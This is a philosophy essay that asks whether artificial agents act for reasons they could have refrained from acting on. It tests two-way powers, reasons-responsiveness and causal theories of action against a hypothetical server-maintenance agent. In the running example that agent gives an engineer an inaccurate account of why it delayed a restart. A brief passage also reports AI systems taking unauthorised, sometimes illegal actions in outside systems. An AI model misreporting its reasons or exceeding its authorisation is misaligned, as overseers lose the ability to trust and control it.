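# Whether Artificial Agents Can Act for Reasons They Could Have Refrained From Acting On

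## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of action say that someone acts for a reason when they do something in light of a consideration, as when a surgeon delays an operation because the patient has a fever. Most work on the subject concerns people, but people now also explain what software does by citing what it had detected or what it was aiming at. It is unclear whether the "because" in those explanations means what it means for the surgeon, or only what it means when a bridge collapses because of rust. Much of the disagreement is over two proposed requirements, that the agent could have refrained from acting on what moved it and that it can say what moved it.

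Suppose a company runs a maintenance agent, a program that looks after servers with little supervision. One server is due for a restart at one in the morning. The agent checks the list of running jobs, detects that a backup is in progress, and postpones the restart until two. If an urgent security patch had been pending, it would have restarted the server at one despite the backup. Later an engineer asks the agent why it waited, and it answers that company policy forbids restarts before two. That policy exists, and the agent complied with it, but it played no part in the delay. The agent would still have waited if there had been no such policy, and it would have restarted the server at one if no backup had been running.

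### Three kinds of reason

"Why did the agent wait?" can mean several things, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sorts reasons by which question they answer. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it motivates anyone. Here, the fact that a backup is running is a normative reason to wait, because a restart would ruin the backup. A motivating reason is the consideration for which the agent acted, which here is also that a backup is running. An explanatory reason is whatever explains the action, which here is a fact about the agent, that it had detected a backup. The state behind such an explanation (a belief, a goal, a learned preference) is called here an explanatory state.

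Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons coincide when all goes well, but they can differ when the agent is mistaken. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so no normative reason of that sort exists. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains the killing. The server agent can make a similar mistake. Suppose the backup finished at midnight but left behind its lock file, the marker a program puts on disk while it works. The agent finds the file and waits. No backup is running, so there is none to count in favour of waiting, but the agent still has the state that explains why it waited.

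The company policy, by contrast, may well be a good reason to wait, so it can count as a normative reason, but it neither moved the agent nor explains anything the agent did. People can also have reasons they do not act on. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone acts on only one of two reasons to hoover early in the morning, which are that there will be no time later and that it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour.

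Some philosophers have treated motivating reasons and explanatory states as the same thing. Donald Davidson, whose 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" shaped the modern debate, took an agent's reason to be a pair of mental states, roughly a desire and a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is now a minority view, partly because people who are deliberating think mostly about their situation rather than their own mental states. Othello, for example, thinks about Desdemona and hardly at all about his own beliefs. The distinction matters even more for machines. Engineers can often find a state inside a program that explains its behaviour, as they can for a thermostat, but it is much harder to show that the program acted in the light of some consideration.

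### Actions and outputs

Not everything that comes out of a program is an action. If the maintenage agent had crashed at ten to one, the server would also have stayed up at one o'clock, but nobody would have postponed anything. Similarly, a separate program that reads the list of jobs and prints "backup running, 97% likely" only produces an output, which a person or another program may or may not act on. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that people do not usually count such systems as agents, whether they recognise handwritten digits or predict protein shapes, because they only predict and categorise.

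Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representing the surroundings and the available options, having goals, attaching expected values to the options, selecting among them, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch scores close to zero. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when the dust gets thick scores modestly, but it differs in kind from a grain of sand in a current, even if the two trace the same path. The maintenance agent would score well above the vacuum cleaner.

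In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin instead draws the line by how a system came to be the way it is. On this account, learning from reward gives rise to goals but learning from labelled examples does not, so spam filters and image classifiers are not agents even in a minimal sense. Language models are hard to classify this way because developers train them mostly to predict text and then often partly by reward.

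Neither test captures what many philosophers have meant by "agent". *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts the computer scientist's agent, which senses its environment and acts on it, with the philosopher's agent, for which things can be "up to" it. The maintenance agent is plainly an agent in the computer scientist's sense. Much of the dispute is about whether the restart was up to it.

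### Two requirements, four combinations

According to the refraining requirement, an agent acts for a reason only if it could have refrained from acting on the state that moved it. A person refrains from something only if she was able to do it and was disposed, or had reason, to do it. The maintenance agent was disposed to wait once it had detected the backup, so the question is whether it was also able to restart regardless. The security patch shows that it would have restarted in somewhat different circumstances. This is enough for philosophers who require only reasons-responsiveness, meaning that the process behind the decision would recognise and react to sufficient reasons to act otherwise. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that current language models arguably have some of this already. Other philosophers also want the agent to have a two-way power, a single power to do the thing or refrain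 from it in the same circumstances, which the security patch does not establish.

According to the report requirement, an agent acts for a reason only if it can report the state that moved it. This differs from a weaker condition that most accounts accept, which is that the agent must believe, or perhaps know, the fact it acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the demand for knowledge with someone who glances at a stopped clock, believes that it is five, and leaves for an appointment. It is five, but on the stricter view that fact did not guide her, because her belief was true only by luck. The maintenance agent has a fair claim to meet both versions of this condition, since it had correctly detected a backup. But the report requirement concerns an agent's knowledge of its own states, and the maintenance agent gave the wrong answer about what had moved it.

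The two requirements are independent, as four versions of the server story show.

| | Can report what moved it | Cannot report what moved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Could have refrained** | A human engineer waits because of the backup, would have restarted for an urgent patch, and mentions the backup when a colleague asks. | The maintenance agent waits because of the backup, would have restarted for an urgent patch, and cites the policy. |
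| **Could not have refrained** | A ten-line script waits whenever a backup is running, whatever else is pending, and writes "waiting: backup running" to its log. | The same script with the logging line deleted. |

The maintenance agent is correctly placed only if reacting to the patch is enough to satisfy "could have refrained" and the agent would cite the policy every time. One wrong answer shows that the agent did not report the reason it acted on, but does not show that it cannot do so.

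The script with the log is the more instructive of the two. Its message is accurate for the right reason, because the same variable that holds up the restart also triggers the message. Yet hardly anyone would say that ten lines of code act for a reason. Since an accurate report is so easy to build, anyone who thinks reports matter has to say what more a report must involve. A person with a washing compulsion may likewise know exactly which fear drives him to wash and still be unable to refrain.

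An agent can meet one of these requirements without meeting another, so each needs its own evidence. Adding a patch and watching the agent restart tests what the agent responds to, but not whether it can say why it waited. Even if the agent truthfully tells the engineer why it waited, that does not show whether it could have done anything else.

### Learning machines and language models

A reinforcement learning agent learns what to do by trial and error. At each step, as described in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025), the agent observes the state of its environment, performs an action, and then receives the new state and a number called the reward. It learns a policy, which gives a probability for each action in each state. Training shifts the policy towards a larger total reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, which lies between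 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A made-up example shows how this could produce the behaviour in the restart case. Suppose γ is 0.9, a completed restart brings a reward of 1, and a ruined backup brings a penalty of 10 one step later. Restarting now is worth 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, while waiting one step and then restarting is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so a well-trained agent waits. Now suppose there is also an open security hole that brings a penalty of 20 one step later if the agent waits. The value of waiting drops to 0.9 × (1 − 20) = −17.1, which is lower than −8, so the agent restarts now.

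*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes model-based algorithms, which use a model of how the environment behaves, from model-free ones, which look for a good policy by trial and error alone. A model-free agent could learn to wait during backups without having any internal representation of a ruined backup. Neither type has a built-in way to answer an engineer's question, so the report requirement would rule out both unless someone added that ability.

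A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculations, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Barolo (2026) explains training in *From Tokens To Agents*. Developers have the model predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text, and they adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the network's connections, so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on more specific material. They typically use examples of instructions with good responses, and then often reinforcement learning with a reward that stands in for human preferences between answers. If the maintenance agent has a learned preference for leaving backups alone, it acquired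 that preference in one of these stages and holds it somewhere in its weights.

The model outputs only probabilities, so a further step, called sampling, picks the token. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes sampling as a function that takes the probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. If "wait" has probability 0.7 and "restart" 0.3, a random number below 0.7 could give "wait" and a higher one "restart". The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats. Users can raise or lower the randomness with a setting called temperature, or remove it by always taking the most likely token. When sampling is random, the same agent facing the same list of jobs may wait on one run and restart on the next. This variation alone is not a reason to say the agent can refrain, because the results of rolling a die vary too.

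Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. The weights normally stay fixed while people use a model, but the activations change with every input. If something in the model registers that a backup is running right now, researchers would therefore look for it in the activations. They can read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one piece of information, and they can also overwrite them to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

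A language model agent is a language model inside what Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) call a scaffolding in *Artificial Persons*, which is software that supports sustained reasoning, planning, memory and the use of tools. Their main examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The model only produces text. As Barolo describes it, the model generates a short structured request that names a function, and an ordinary program runs that function and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. In the maintenance agent, for example, the model generates a request for the list of jobs, the program adds the list to the text, and the model then generates a request to move the restart to two o'clock.

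The engineer's question is then added to the same text, and the model generates its answer one token at a time, as it does all its output. The answer need not depend on the activations that led to the postponement. A policy document in the text, or just the fact that people often cite policy to justify such delays, could be enough to produce the answer the engineer got, without the agent lying or malfunctioning.

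### What turns on the answer

The question bears on moral responsibility. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, counts an agent as morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it, and asks whether a reinforcement learning agent could ever qualify. Praise often depends on the agent's reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who runs into a burning house to save a child, but only in the hope of a reward, does the right thing and earns no moral credit for it. If machines have no motivating reasons at all, it is hard to see how they could deserve this sort of credit or blame, which would then have to go to the people around them or to nobody.

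An AI system's actions can go unattributed, at least for a while. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) discusses security incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions in outside systems, and observes that no one had ascribed those actions to any particular agent, either the company or the individual developers. Fourie proposes separating legal from moral agency. A corporation can own property and be sued without anyone first settling whether it has an inner life, and the law might treat an AI system similarly. So even if AI systems cannot act for reasons they could have refrained from acting on, that would not by itself exempt their conduct from the law.

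On some accounts, moral status also depends on whether a machine can act for reasons. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual division between moral agents, who have responsibilities, and moral patients, who have rights because harm to them matters, and notes that people normally assume every agent is also a patient. Many philosophers base moral status on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and on their view it makes little difference whether a machine acts for reasons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar instead start from John Rawls's political philosophy, in which a person is anyone with a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience.

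On that view the restart case matters because Rawls's sense of justice includes a desire to act "from (and not merely in accordance with)" principles of justice. The maintenance agent acted in accordance with the company's policy and named it afterwards, but did not act from it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think any current system has the two capacities, and they expect a future one would most likely get them only if its developers set out to build them in.

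## What it means that an agent could have refrained

Whether the maintenance agent could have restarted the server despite the backup depends on what "could" requires. One proposal is a two-way power, another is reasons-responsiveness, and a third is only that restarting was open to the agent given its beliefs, desires and options.

### Two-way powers

Water dissolves copper sulphate whenever the conditions are right, and it cannot do otherwise. Most powers of objects are one-way in this sense. The *Introduction* (2026) to a journal issue on two-way powers contrasts these one-way powers with a person's power to raise her arm or leave it where it is.

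*Agency and Two-way Powers* (Alvarez 2013) breaks the idea into ability, opportunity and control. Someone who can cook omelettes keeps that ability when she is not cooking, and she has the opportunity to use it when there are eggs and a pan. Her ability is a two-way power if, when she has the opportunity, it is up to her whether she cooks. Hearing is not a two-way power, because if her ears work and nothing interferes, she will hear a noise whether or not she chooses to.

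Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, sets a stronger requirement: an agent must be able to act or not act at a given moment with all prior conditions held fixed, including the agent's own psychology. She argues that acting involves settling something. If earlier causes had already made an action inevitable, the agent would have nothing left to settle, and the action would be just another event. She does not think this power requires conscious deliberation, and she expects many animals to have it.

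The philosopher Kim Frost has argued that, on some fairly plausible assumptions, nothing could have a two-way power. As Steward reports the argument, it starts from the usual view that what a power is depends at least partly on what it is a power to do. If a single description, such as "deal with the scheduled restart", covers both waiting and restarting, then the agent has one ordinary power that it uses differently on different nights. Similarly, a person who can cry on any day of the week does not have a seven-way power to cry. If no single description covers both, then nothing unites the power to wait and the power to restart, and the agent has two ordinary powers. Either way, two-way powers no longer distinguish agents from everything else.

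Alvarez gives a reason to think two ordinary powers would not be enough. A one-way power operates whenever its conditions hold. If the conditions held for both the power to wait and the power to restart, the agent would have to do both at once, which is impossible. Buckareff replies in *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers* that opposed powers can weaken or cancel each other. In his example, a dinner guest called Soren wants some cherry pie but also wants to avoid empty calories. The smell of the pie adds weight to taking it, and a full stomach adds weight to declining. If one side outweighs the other, Soren decides accordingly, and if they balance, he makes no decision, so he never both takes the pie and declines it.

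That seems to answer the argument. Buckareff concludes that Soren has a two-way power, but that it consists of many one-way powers in the right arrangement, as a molecule's power to bond comes from the powers of its atoms and the relations between them. Nothing in this account rules out machines having such a power. The account also falls short of what Steward wants, because it is compatible with Soren's decision being able to go only one way once all the weights are fixed.

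In her own reply to Frost, Steward accepts that the power has only one kind of exercise but denies that this makes it one-way. Singing is the only exercise of the power to sing, and a singer who stays silent is not exercising it. The "two ways" are that, when she has the chance to sing, she may use the power or not use it. This avoids the dilemma and explains why there are two ways, since any power can only be used or not used. But the argument now depends on the claim that both were possible with every prior condition fixed, which her opponents deny. The reply therefore shows that the idea of a two-way power makes sense, but not that anyone has such a power.

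Frost thinks Aristotle can help two-way powers survive his dilemma. He drops the assumption that whenever an agent exercises a power, it does what the power is properly a power to do. A doctor who knows the steps towards health thereby knows the steps away from it, and can use the same knowledge to heal a patient or to harm one. Steward doubts that this generalises, since it is hard to say what would correspond to the opposite of health for someone's knowledge of French or chemistry. According to the *Introduction*, Frost has since argued that Aristotle's account has little to do with freedom. The server case supports this view. An agent that knows how to protect a backup may well know how to ruin one, but this leaves open whether the agent could have acted differently on the night in question.

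Buckareff also objects that if an agent's reasons do not help cause the exercise of a power of Steward's kind, it is unclear how they explain why the agent used it as it did. He compares her view to that of the medieval philosopher William of Auvergne, who likened the will to a king and reason to a counsellor whose advice the king may ignore. On such a view, Buckareff says, a decision starts to look like the decay of a uranium atom. This objection matters more here than the one about counting powers, because it would be a problem for the refraining requirement, which was supposed to help identify when an agent acts for a reason.

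Steward once thought that a piece of radium had a two-way power, because it might or might not emit a particle at a given moment, but she now considers this a mistake. Water in a bowl has the power to dissolve salt right now, since it will do so if someone adds salt. But nobody can get radium to emit a particle at a chosen moment, and whether it does so then depends on nothing about the radium at the time. This is a good account of what radium lacks, but it explains less about what a person adds. Alvarez remarks that an action which the agent's motives do not necessitate may be a matter of choice rather than chance, but she grants that a proper answer would take much more, and Buckareff's question is still open.

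### What is possible given beliefs and goals

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also thinks that free agents need alternatives, but he looks for them at a different level. On his account, a system has free will if it acts on beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and has the right kind of control over its actions. He argues that anyone who explains behaviour by beliefs and desires already assumes that there are alternatives. An economist who explains what a consumer bought supposes that the consumer could have bought other things, compared them in some way and picked one. The engineer's question, why the agent waited rather than restarted, has the same form.

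A computer's exact state may determine what it does next, which suggests that it could not have refrained. List replies that what is possible depends on which description of the state we hold fixed, and that a less detailed description rules out fewer actions.

Here is a hypothetical example of how that could work for the maintenance agent. Suppose that at one o'clock it believes that a backup will run until two and that a moderately urgent patch is waiting. It wants to keep backups intact and close security holes, and it can either wait or restart. Call this description D. Many exact states of the computer fit D. In state A the backup comes first in the model's input, and in state B the patch does. The order doesn't affect what the agent believes or wants, but it slightly changes the activations and therefore the probabilities of waiting and restarting. The program always takes the more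 likely option.

| Exact state | Fits D? | Probability of "wait" | Probability of "restart" | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 0.52 | 0.48 | Waits |
| B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.52 | Restarts |

The agent can only wait in state A and can only restart in state B, but given D alone it can do either. List calls both acts agential possibilities. More generally, an act x is possible given D when f(s) = x for at least one state s that fits D, where f(s) is what the agent does from exact state s. The agent is therefore deterministic at the level of its exact states and indeterministic at the level of its beliefs and goals, and List sees no conflict between the two.

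This can seem far too easy to satisfy, because almost anything has alternatives if it is described vaguely enough. Describing a tossed coin only as "spinning upwards" leaves open whether it will land heads or tails, even if its exact speed and angle fix the result. But nobody concludes that a coin that lands heads has refrained from landing tails.

List responds by attributing free will to a system only where treating it as an agent that makes choices explains it clearly better than not doing so. That excludes thermostats and, he argues, chess computers. It also excludes the coin, because beliefs and goals explain nothing about coins, and the ten-line script, whose code is already a short and complete explanation. A language model agent is more likely to pass this test, since going through billions of multiplications would be a hopeless way to explain why it postponed a restart. List treats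 a successful explanation as evidence of a real capacity, much as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists, so on his view an agent's freedom does not depend on how good people are at reading its code.

The answer deals with the coin, but the worked example still faces a deeper version of Buckareff's complaint. States A and B differ only in the order of two lines of text, which is no reason either to wait or to restart. The agent's beliefs and goals are the same in both states, so they cannot explain why it waited rather than restarted.

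Removing the patch does not help either. With only a backup to consider, every exact state that fits the description may lead the agent to wait. Its beliefs and goals then explain the waiting very well, but by the formula above restarting is no longer possible. List would not want this result, because he insists that he could order alcohol in restaurants, even though he never does and his friends can predict that he won't. To keep that claim, he has to count an option as open even when the agent's preferences rule out taking it. His account of explanation suggests the same, because in it the agent first has options and then selects among them according to its preferences. But then something other than the formula has to show that the option was real. The natural evidence would be that the agent takes the option when it has reason to.

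### Frankfurt's cases and responsiveness to reasons

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if they could not have done anything else. In the version that Steward discusses, Jones kills Smith with an axe, of his own accord. Unknown to him, Black has been watching, and would have interfered with Jones's brain to ensure the killing if Jones had not gone through with it. Black never intervenes. It seems that Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, but also that he is just as much to blame as if Black had not been there. If so, responsibility depends on how the action actually came about.

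Such cases are easy to build for software. Suppose the company installs a guard program that turns any request to restart at one o'clock into a request to wait. The agent detects the backup and asks to wait, so the guard does nothing. The server could not have restarted at one, but the guard did not contribute to the agent's waiting.

Defenders of two-way powers reply that Frankfurt's cases still leave the agent an alternative. According to Steward, if Black had stepped in, Jones would have been an instrument, like the axe, and would not have exercised his own power to kill. So Jones could have refrained from exercising that power, even though he could not have avoided being a cause of Smith's death. Alvarez similarly denies that manipulating a person's brain to make his finger move makes him act. She also discusses John Locke's example of a man who wakes up in a room with someone he longs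 to see and gladly stays, not knowing that the door is locked. He could not have left, but he could have chosen to leave, for instance by trying the door.

The maintenance agent is in much the same position as Locke's man, since it could have sent the request to restart, which the guard would then have changed. A different guard might work inside the model's output step and set the probability of "restart" to zero whenever it was about to exceed that of "wait". The agent then could not even have sent the request to restart. Steward could still say that a request to wait produced in this way would have been the guard's doing, not the agent's. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes we can already tell which processes belong to the agent.

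John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza accept from Frankfurt's cases that responsibility does not require alternatives. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, they require reasons-responsiveness instead. They ask what the mechanism that actually produced the action, which for Jones is his ordinary deliberation, would do in other circumstances with Black absent. Reasons-responsiveness combines receptivity, the capacity to recognise what reasons there are, with reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises.

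A weakly responsive mechanism needs to recognise and act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in only one possible scenario. Fischer and Ravizza consider this too little for responsibility. They require moderate reasons-responsiveness, which means that the mechanism must recognise reasons regularly, in a pattern an observer could understand, and that some of those reasons must be moral. It still needs to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in only one scenario, because they hold that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any. A weak-willed smoker who sees every good reason to stop, but would stop for only one of them, is therefore still responsible for smoking.

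Suppose that security patches carry an urgency score out of ten and that a score of seven or more is a sufficient reason to restart during a backup. An agent that would restart for a seven, but treats an eight, nine or ten as no reason at all, is only weakly responsive, because the pattern of reasons it recognizes makes no sense. Another agent might rank all the patches correctly and restart for a ten, but otherwise tend to wait. That agent meets the moderate standard as far as practical reasons go, even though it does the right thing no more often than the first.

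List agrees with those who think a free choice requires alternatives, and he tests this view on the case of Martin Luther. When Luther had to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, he supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Daniel Dennett argued that Luther chose freely even though he could not have chosen otherwise. List thinks Luther was able to recant but unwilling, because recanting would have meant abandoning his values. Alvarez agrees, and compares Luther to a relative who says she cannot put you up for the night.

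Alvarez treats compulsions, such as a compulsion to wash, the same way. She doubts that people who have them are really unable to refrain, because they often plan carefully and stop when circumstances require it, and because treatment depends on getting them to refrain a little at a time. She also considers a mother who rushes into a burning house to save her children and seems unable to hold back. If someone told the mother that going in would make her children more likely to die, she would surely stay out. Alvarez concludes that the mother was able to stay out all along and lacked only a motive to do so.

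That last argument uses responsiveness to reasons as evidence of an ability to refrain, which makes the two approaches nearly the same here. The inference is not conclusive, because the warning might have given the mother an ability she did not have before. But it can help explain why a language model answers a request with "I can't do that". The model may lack the tool it would need, or it may have the tool and a strong learned preference against using it. If some further fact about the situation would lead it to go ahead, the second explanation is more likely.

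### The same model with and without random sampling

If the maintenance agent's language model always takes the most likely token, the same weights and the same text produce the same request every time. The agent then has no two-way power of Steward's kind, because the prior conditions allow only one action. This does not affect List's account, since the worked example above was already deterministic. Nor does it affect Fischer and Ravizza's account, which depends only on how the agent would behave if its reasons were different.

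With random sampling switched on, the probabilities are again 0.7 for "wait" and 0.3 for "restart". Programs usually compute the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the seed is among the prior conditions, the sampled run is just as deterministic as the run without sampling. If the numbers come from a physically random source instead, both outcomes are possible even with everything earlier fixed. Steward requires this, but also requires that the outcome be up to the agent. A random number is not up to the agent, just as the emission of a particle is not up to the radium that emits it.

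The comparison with radium is slightly unfair, because the model's probabilities depend on its input. An urgent patch might cut the probability of "wait" from 0.7 to 0.05. But the model would be just as sensitive to the patch without sampling. The random number only makes the agent wait despite the patch in one run in twenty. On List's reading, sampling is just one more detail that the higher-level description omits. For Fischer and Ravizza, it makes the agent slightly less reliable in reacting to its reasons. So randomness does not help on any of the three readings.

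Steward would exclude the maintenance agent in any case, because she now thinks no inanimate thing has two-way powers. She does not claim to have proved this. She suggests that life may have brought a new kind of power into the world and concedes that someone might find arguments against the idea.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, June 2026) defends a broader negative conclusion about language models. Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that takes on commitments, and that such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake on the thermometer's part. Keshet thinks that a language model's outputs likewise have meaning only because people interpret them.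 Variation between runs does not change this, he argues, since it "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He reaches the same conclusion about models that reason step by step or compare several candidate answers, because they usually select by likelihood, consistency or an external score rather than by weighing reasons as reasons.

The claim in Keshet's title is right, and Steward's discussion of radium supports it. But it shows only that random variation is not evidence of choice. Even if a model doesn't choose by sampling, it could choose in some other way, so the broader conclusion depends on the premises about meaning and commitment. Keshet supports those premises partly by describing how developers train models to predict text, and he says that sampling plays no role in training. That is true of next-token prediction, but not of reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, where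 the model has to generate answers by sampling before they can be rewarded.

Keshet's reply to compatibilists, who hold that free will does not require indeterminism, bears most directly on refraining. He accepts their general approach but says that models fail even their conditions, because "statistical correlations rather than reasons-responsive control" govern what models do. Statistical correlations and reasons-responsive control do not obviously exclude each other. As far as behaviour goes, reasons-responsiveness depends on what a mechanism would do if the reasons were different, and a mechanism that works by learned statistics might do the right thing across a wide range of cases. Testing this requires varying the reasons. Keshet offers one relevant observation, that a model may insist on keeping promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in another. If a model did this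 with no relevant difference between the conversations, it would count against regular receptivity.

Maria Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (November 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about current models. She argues that critics who point to next-token prediction confuse what developers trained a network to do with how the network does it. She credits current models with weak reasons-responsiveness because they balance demands that no fixed rule could reconcile. Developers want them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict, as they do for a person whose friend asks for an opinion on a mediocre novel. To handle such requests well, a model has to work out what the user wants and how much truth the situation calls for. She asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not also respond to its own.

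One answer to her question is that a route planner tracks where its user wants to go without wanting to go anywhere itself. But the claim about weak responsiveness does not depend on this step, and as a claim about behaviour it is very likely true. Models plainly act differently when relevant facts change, and the weak standard requires only one suitable case.

This condition is too easy to meet. The ten-line script waits when a backup is running and restarts when none is. The absence of a backup is a good reason to restart on schedule, so the script meets the condition by doing the right thing in at least one other scenario. One way to exclude the script is to count only scenarios in which the backup is still running and something else outweighs it. This also better fits the refraining requirement, which concerns whether the agent could have refrained from acting on a state it was actually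 in. On this version the script fails, and the maintenance agent passes because of the patch. Another way is to require that a mechanism recognise reasons and not merely detect facts, but that reopens the dispute with Keshet about what a model's states mean to it.

Sekatskaya also writes that a digital agent is able to act otherwise if different external choices, together with its stable character, would have led it to a different and coherent decision. Alvarez rejects conditional accounts of this kind because they make the ability depend on factors outside the agent's control and so turn it back into a one-way power. This objection is fair if refraining requires a two-way power, but it does not apply to Fischer and Ravizza, who do not require one.

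Neither paper shows whether current models meet the moderate standard. Keshet argues mainly from how models work, and Sekatskaya from the mere fact that they cope with conflicting demands. Meeting the standard depends on the pattern of cases in which a model sees a reason to do otherwise. A maintenance agent that restarts for one urgent patch might be responding to the danger, or only to the word "urgent". An engineer could test this by describing a patch for an equally serious danger without using the word, and then using the word for something trivial.

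## What makes a state the agent's reason and not only a cause

Even if the maintenance agent could have restarted the server at one, in whichever sense of "could" matters, that does not settle whether it acted for a reason when it waited. Detecting the backup caused it to wait, but that is not enough to make the detection its reason, since rust causes bridges to collapse and nobody thinks bridges have reasons.

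### Davidson's causes and the climber

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair of desire and belief would make sense of the trip, but Larry goes for the haircut. Davidson explained this by saying that the first pair caused him to go and the second did not. He thought nobody had another way to distinguish the reason someone acted on from a reason they merely had, and philosophers still call the demand for an alternative "Davidson's Challenge".

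The server agent's case is like Larry's, with the company policy in place of the cream soda. Davidson's view gives the right result, because only the backup caused the delay. But Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, points out that Davidson gave only necessary conditions. A reason has to be a cause, but a matching belief and desire can cause something without being the agent's reason for it.

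Some philosophers reject the causal answer and hold that reasons explain an action by its goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can identify the reason an agent acted on with claims about what the agent would have done if the facts had been different. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. The server story includes claims of this kind about the backup and the policy, so both camps can agree about which consideration moved the agent.

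Davidson himself showed that causation is not enough. In 1973 he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The climber's belief and desire fit what happened and caused it, but he did not drop the man for a reason. He did not choose to let go. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

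Software can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose that on another night the agent detects a backup that it aims to protect, and this sends it into a loop. It keeps checking the list of jobs until it runs out of time and shuts down, without deciding whether to restart the server. The server stays up and the backup survives. The agent's belief and goal caused this outcome, and they would have made sense of waiting, but they were not reasons for which the agent waited.

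Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, distinguishes the climber from a gunman whose shot misses but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. Unlike the climber, the gunman acted on purpose when he fired. Philosophers have tried to avoid counting such killings as intentional by requiring that events follow the agent's plan. Keil objects that plans are never complete and that events nearly always depart from them a little, usually without making the action less intentional.

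Others have required that the causes work in the normal way and left scientists to find out what that way is. David Armstrong compared the climber to a computer with disorganised internal processes. Keil replies that nothing in the climber's reasoning malfunctioned, and that the distinction between normal and deviant causes, like the one between a medicine's effects and its side effects, is not found in nature. The case of the stalled agent supports him, since the processor may have carried out every instruction correctly. Keil concludes, as Davidson did, that nobody can say in general what "the right way" is.

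He may be right about a general definition, but one of the repairs suggests a test. Several philosophers require the behaviour to be sensitive to what the situation calls for. The unnerved climber would have loosened his grip even if he had realised that letting go would achieve nothing because a latch fastened the rope to his hips. The stalled agent would likewise have kept looping even if the loop had put the backup at risk.

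### States that make the difference

List uses a test that he developed with the philosopher Peter Menzies. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the person did not have the state, they would not perform the action.
2. If the person had the state in other similar circumstances, they would also perform the action.

The agent's detection of the backup meets both conditions. Without it, the agent would have restarted at one, and on similar nights the agent waits whenever it detects a backup. Its representation of the company policy meets neither condition, because the agent would still have waited without the policy, and would have restarted with the policy but no backup.

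The test also helps answer the worry that the real cause of an action must be the exact underlying physical or numerical state. List argues that such states are too fine-grained to explain actions. If the agent had read the same jobs in a different order, its activations would have been slightly different and it would still have waited. Its waiting therefore depended on detecting the backup and not on those exact activations.

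The second counterfactual depends on which situations count as similar. Nights with an urgent patch should not count, because the agent then restarts despite the backup. Random sampling is also a problem, since an agent that waits with a probability of 0.7 will sometimes restart when nothing relevant has changed. Requiring only that the state make waiting much more likely would probably fix the sampling problem.

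A harder case arises when the agent detects both a backup and a database migration on the same night, and either would have been enough to make it wait. Neither detection passes the first counterfactual, since the other would still have made the agent wait, but it is natural to say that the agent waited for both reasons.

The climber also passes the test if such thoughts reliably unnerve him. He would have held on if he had not wished to be rid of the weight, and the same wish would make him lose his grip on any similar climb. List's other two conditions for free will, intentional agency and alternative possibilities, do not obviously exclude him either. The test works well for identifying the state that explains the behaviour, but passing it does not make that state a reason.

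### States that learning put to use

According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, whether a state is the agent's reason depends on how it came to have its effect. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) gives Dretske's three conditions for a type of behaviour to count as action. First, states of some type inside the system must correlate with a feature of its surroundings. Second, the system must learn to produce the behaviour when it is in those states. Third, it must learn this partly because of the correlation.

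In Butlin's example, a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and as pecking at them brings tasty food, a connection forms between the state and the pecking. This connection forms because the state indicates red pellets. Dretske therefore holds that the state causes the pecking because of what it represents.

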